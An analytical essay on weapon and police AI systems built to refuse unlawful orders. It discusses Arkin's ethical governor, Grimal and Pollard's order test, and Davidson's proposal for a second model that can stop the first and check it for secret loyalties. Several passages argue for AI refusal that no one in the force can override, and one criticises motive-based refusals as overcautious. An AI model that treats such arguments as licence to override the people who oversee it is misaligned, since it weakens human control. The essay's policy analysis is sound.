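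An order to shell a hospital falls under both rules because it is illegal and endangers others. Slavkovik and colleagues have the machine check safety before legality, so the ban on overriding would probably apply first. That seems right, and it means that liability is the wrong test for most unlawful military orders, because the officer who accepts it is not the one who gets hurt.

### Arkin's ethical governor

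The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early version of a weapon that can refuse to fire, with a $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office. His "ethical governor" sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapons. It lets the robot fire only if the laws of war and the rules of engagement don't prohibit it and the mission's orders oblige the robot to engage that target. This partly answers the worry about turning permission into an order, because people have to name the permitted targets beforehand, but the robot still has no discretion to spare one of them.

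Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, added a procedure for overriding the governor:

1. The screen shows each prohibition that the shot would violate, with an explanation.
2. The operator ticks off each one to acknowledge it.
3. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, enters a separate code.
4. The system notifies military lawyers and international authorities.

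Once soldiers override the robot, it counts as an extension of them, and they take full responsibility for what it does. Stopping the robot from firing is much simpler, because one operator can do it at once without giving a reason.

This asymmetry is the best idea in the design, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken killing. But the logic that Arkin and colleagues describe for it is flawed, because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator blocks a shot that the governor had allowed, and the governor then detects civilians and withdraws its permission. Taken literally, the override would now reverse that refusal, and the weapon could fire. A fielded system would need separate controls for stopping a shot and forcing one.

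Arkin and colleagues were unsure whether to let anyone override the system's refusal to fire. They justified the override with the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that a leader may break the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". But they thought it might be wise to leave the override out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

Requiring a second key from an immediate superior is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the superior may have ordered the crime. A soldier at My Lai would have had to ask Lieutenant Calley, who ordered the killings. The notice to international authorities is a better safeguard because it goes outside the chain of command, but few armed forces are likely to accept it for the same reason. In *Ethical Robots*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Arkin said he hoped the lawyers' review would discourage illegal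 attacks, but he could not say whether the Pentagon intended to use his system.

### Grimal and Pollard's test for orders

Grimal and Pollard conclude that robots should sometimes refuse orders. Their system first checks that an order is authentic. It then assesses distinction, proportionality and precautions, and reassesses them as the facts change. If the order passes, the system checks it against other treaties, military manuals and rules of engagement. If an order fails at any stage, the system responds in one of three ways. In "passive refusal", it reports the problem and lets the officer give a similar order. "Active refusal" rejects the order but still allows similar ones, while "preventative refusal" rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future.

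The response depends on the setting. In a dogfight, the system might calculate that debris from the enemy aircraft would fall on troops the pilot cannot see. Grimal and Pollard suggest passive or active refusal in that case, and accept that this may slightly increase the pilot's risk. A robot ordered to get information from prisoners "by any means necessary" should ask for clarification. If nobody can provide it, the robot should still refuse to torture, even if a national manual permits the methods, because states may use manuals to interpret treaties but not to weaken them.

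Their test also checks for bad motives, so it would reject an order that complies with humanitarian law if the person giving it seemed to be acting out of revenge or self-preservation. That goes well beyond legal refusal and would probably lead to many wrongful refusals, since frightened and angry officers often give lawful orders. A warning would be more proportionate.

The article is inconsistent on nuclear weapons. In its detailed discussion, it recommends passive refusal, which it describes as "a word of caution", because strategic decisions should remain with humans. In its conclusion, it says the system should abort a launch if it finds any red flags. A warning alone cannot abort a launch, so a designer would have to choose between the two recommendations.

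Grimal and Pollard compare their system to anti-stall software, which lowers an aircraft's nose when the pilot climbs too steeply. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunction in such software grounded Boeing's 737 Max fleet. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after the software acted on bad readings from a single sensor and kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. The comparison supports their case for correcting human error, but the crashes also show why people need a way to stop the machine and why a safety system should not depend on one source of data.

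### A second system that can stop the first

Tom Davidson proposes another alternative to relying on a single system's refusals, in which one company's model controls a military robot and another company's model can shut it down. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he adds that the companies should train their models separately, with different software and methods, and have each model audit the other for secret loyalties. If one model turned out to be secretly loyal to a plotter, there would then be no strong reason to suspect the other.

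Like Arkin's operator, the second system can stop an action but not start one. If corrupt, it could paralyse a force, which is serious in a battle, but it could not use the robot to attack anybody. The two systems need independent information as well as independent training, since they will probably both accept a strike if they read the same outdated target file.

It also matters who controls the stopping model. Under the presidential memorandum of June 2026, no company may keep the power to disable a system that US forces depend on, so the stopping model would have to run on government servers. If the same commander controls both models, that commander can turn the stopping model off.

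### An incoming missile

A crew with 90 seconds to intercept a missile has no time for referral or a second person's authorization, so the system should apply rules that lawyers approved in advance, and it should only warn and log. The most useful warning is about the target's identity. Grimal and Pollard think their test might have detected the signal that the Iranian airliner was transmitting when the USS *Vincennes* shot it down in 1988. Reading "this aircraft is transmitting as civilian" would delay a crew by a second or two.

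Arkin and colleagues describe a suitable control, a "two-trigger" pull, in which the first pull brings up the warning and the second fires the weapon. A battery could require the second pull only when the software detects a specific conflict, so an ordinary interception would still take one. Any operator should be able to stop a shot, but giving a second AI system that power would be risky, because a mistake by that system could let the missile through.

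### A building on old records

When planners prepare a strike days ahead, they have time for referral. Warnings alone are not enough, since officials reportedly ignored them before the Minab strike. A second signature adds little if both officers read the same file. The system should keep the target on hold until someone adds new information, such as a recent satellite image, and records what it shows.

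This is practical if not too many records are overdue. If 200 of 1,000 targets needed a new check and each took fifteen minutes, five analysts could finish in a ten-hour shift. Sometimes a check is impossible, for example because of cloud cover or because a launcher is about to move. A named officer outside the team that proposed the strike could then override the hold and record a reason for investigators to read later. Such an override can be lawful because the law requires only feasible precautions.

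If a record shows that the building is now a working school, there is no doubt for a second officer to resolve. The system should refuse unless new evidence shows that the building has become a military objective.

### Peaceful protesters

Suppose a police commander orders an AI system to track the phones of everyone at a peaceful march, without a warrant or any suspicion of a crime. The commander would learn nothing new from a warning. A referral within the police force would probably go to a deputy the commander appointed. The system should refuse, and nobody in the force should be able to override the refusal.

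An override defeats the purpose here because the commander needs only one willing colleague to give the second approval, rather than the cooperation of a large staff who might object. If only 5% of officers would agree, a commander with 1,000 officers could choose from about 50. Having to accept liability doesn't deter people who expect their own side to control the prosecutors.

The police still need a way to do lawful work. If a judge issues a warrant for the phone of one marcher suspected of planning an attack, the system should comply. This would not be an override, because the warrant makes the order lawful. In an emergency that cannot wait for a warrant, the system could accept a request limited to one phone and a few hours, and immediately send the court a copy. An officer who invented the emergency would then have to explain it to someone outside the force.

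The court could also control the stop function that Davidson wants a second system to have. The court's model would receive each tracking request and could cut off access to the phone data, but could not order any tracking itself. This would protect the marchers only while the court is independent. A government that had filled the courts with loyalists could get real warrants from them, with no forged document or missing signature for the system to detect.
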